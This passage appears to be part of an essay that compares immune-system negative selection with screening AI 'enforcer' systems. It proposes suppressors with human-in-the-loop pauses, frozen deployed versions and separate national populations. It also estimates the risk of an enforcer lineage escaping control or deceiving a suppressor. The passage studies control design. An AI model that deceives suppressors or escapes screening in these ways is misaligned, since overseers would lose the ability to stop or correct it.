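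Forrest and colleagues also gave each computer its own random set of detectors. In one test, a single set missed a small change to a program 24 per cent of the time. Five computers with independent sets would all miss it only 0.08 per cent of the time. Independent sets do not help against a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the protected file, since no set contains a detector for those pieces. Forrest and colleagues suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer, so that a virus could not match the strings on every computer.

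The method assumes that the file is clean when the program makes the detectors. If a virus is already there, the program discards every detector that would have found it. Similarly, a flaw in a reference model would make faulty enforcers look normal. The method also works best for files that rarely change, but the harmless software that enforcers must leave alone changes every day.

### What an agency could copy

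Enforcers would learn from examples, so the exponential amount of work needed to generate random detectors would not apply to them directly. But the factor (1 − *p*)<sup>*s*</sup> still shows why screening is hard. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of harmless system and a candidate has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each kind. Its chance of attacking none of them is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. An agency that required a perfect record would reject more than 99 per cent of candidates, so in practice it would probably release some with known or unknown faults. Testing every enforcer on a wide collection of harmless systems before release would still be worthwhile. The collection would need samples from places that developers might forget, just as the thymus needs samples of insulin.

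Because some faults would get through, the agency would also want dedicated suppressors. These could be separate systems used only to restrain enforcers. They could recognise harmless targets and make enforcers pause, and they could stand enforcers down after an outbreak, as regulatory T cells calm the immune response. If a rogue lineage deceived a suppressor, the damage would be smaller if the suppressor could only pause an attack until a human decided whether to continue, though the pause would give the lineage time to spread.

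B cells must mutate during an infection to keep up with it, and they do not go back through their original screening. The agency can avoid this danger, because developers can keep deployed enforcers frozen, improve copies elsewhere and screen every new version. A line of enforcers that escaped one check would then be unable to multiply and escape the next, as long as its notes and instructions were frozen too.

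The way evolution set the strength of these checks is much harder to copy. A thymus that deleted too many T cells would leave the body open to infection, while one that deleted too few would let T cells attack the body. Natural selection adjusted this balance over hundreds of millions of years, yet autoimmune diseases still affect 5 to 10 per cent of people. An agency would have to choose its thresholds with hardly any record of past failures, against opponents that might change within days.

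Immune systems could also evolve despite their failures, because one animal can die of autoimmune disease without endangering its species. If such a disease killed one animal in 10,000 each year, a population of a million would lose about 100 a year, with little effect on its size. But if one connected enforcer population protected the whole world and had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of escaping control for good, the chance of losing everything would be about 1 per cent per century.

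Countries could reduce this danger by running separate enforcer populations that shared no keys, notes or updates, so that each resembled a separate body. If one population failed, the other countries could learn from it. But the separation would make it harder to pursue a rogue lineage across borders. It would also be less secure than the separation between animals, because a T cell that attacks its own body almost never gets into another one, while an enforcer that can break into machines might well get into a neighbouring country's network.
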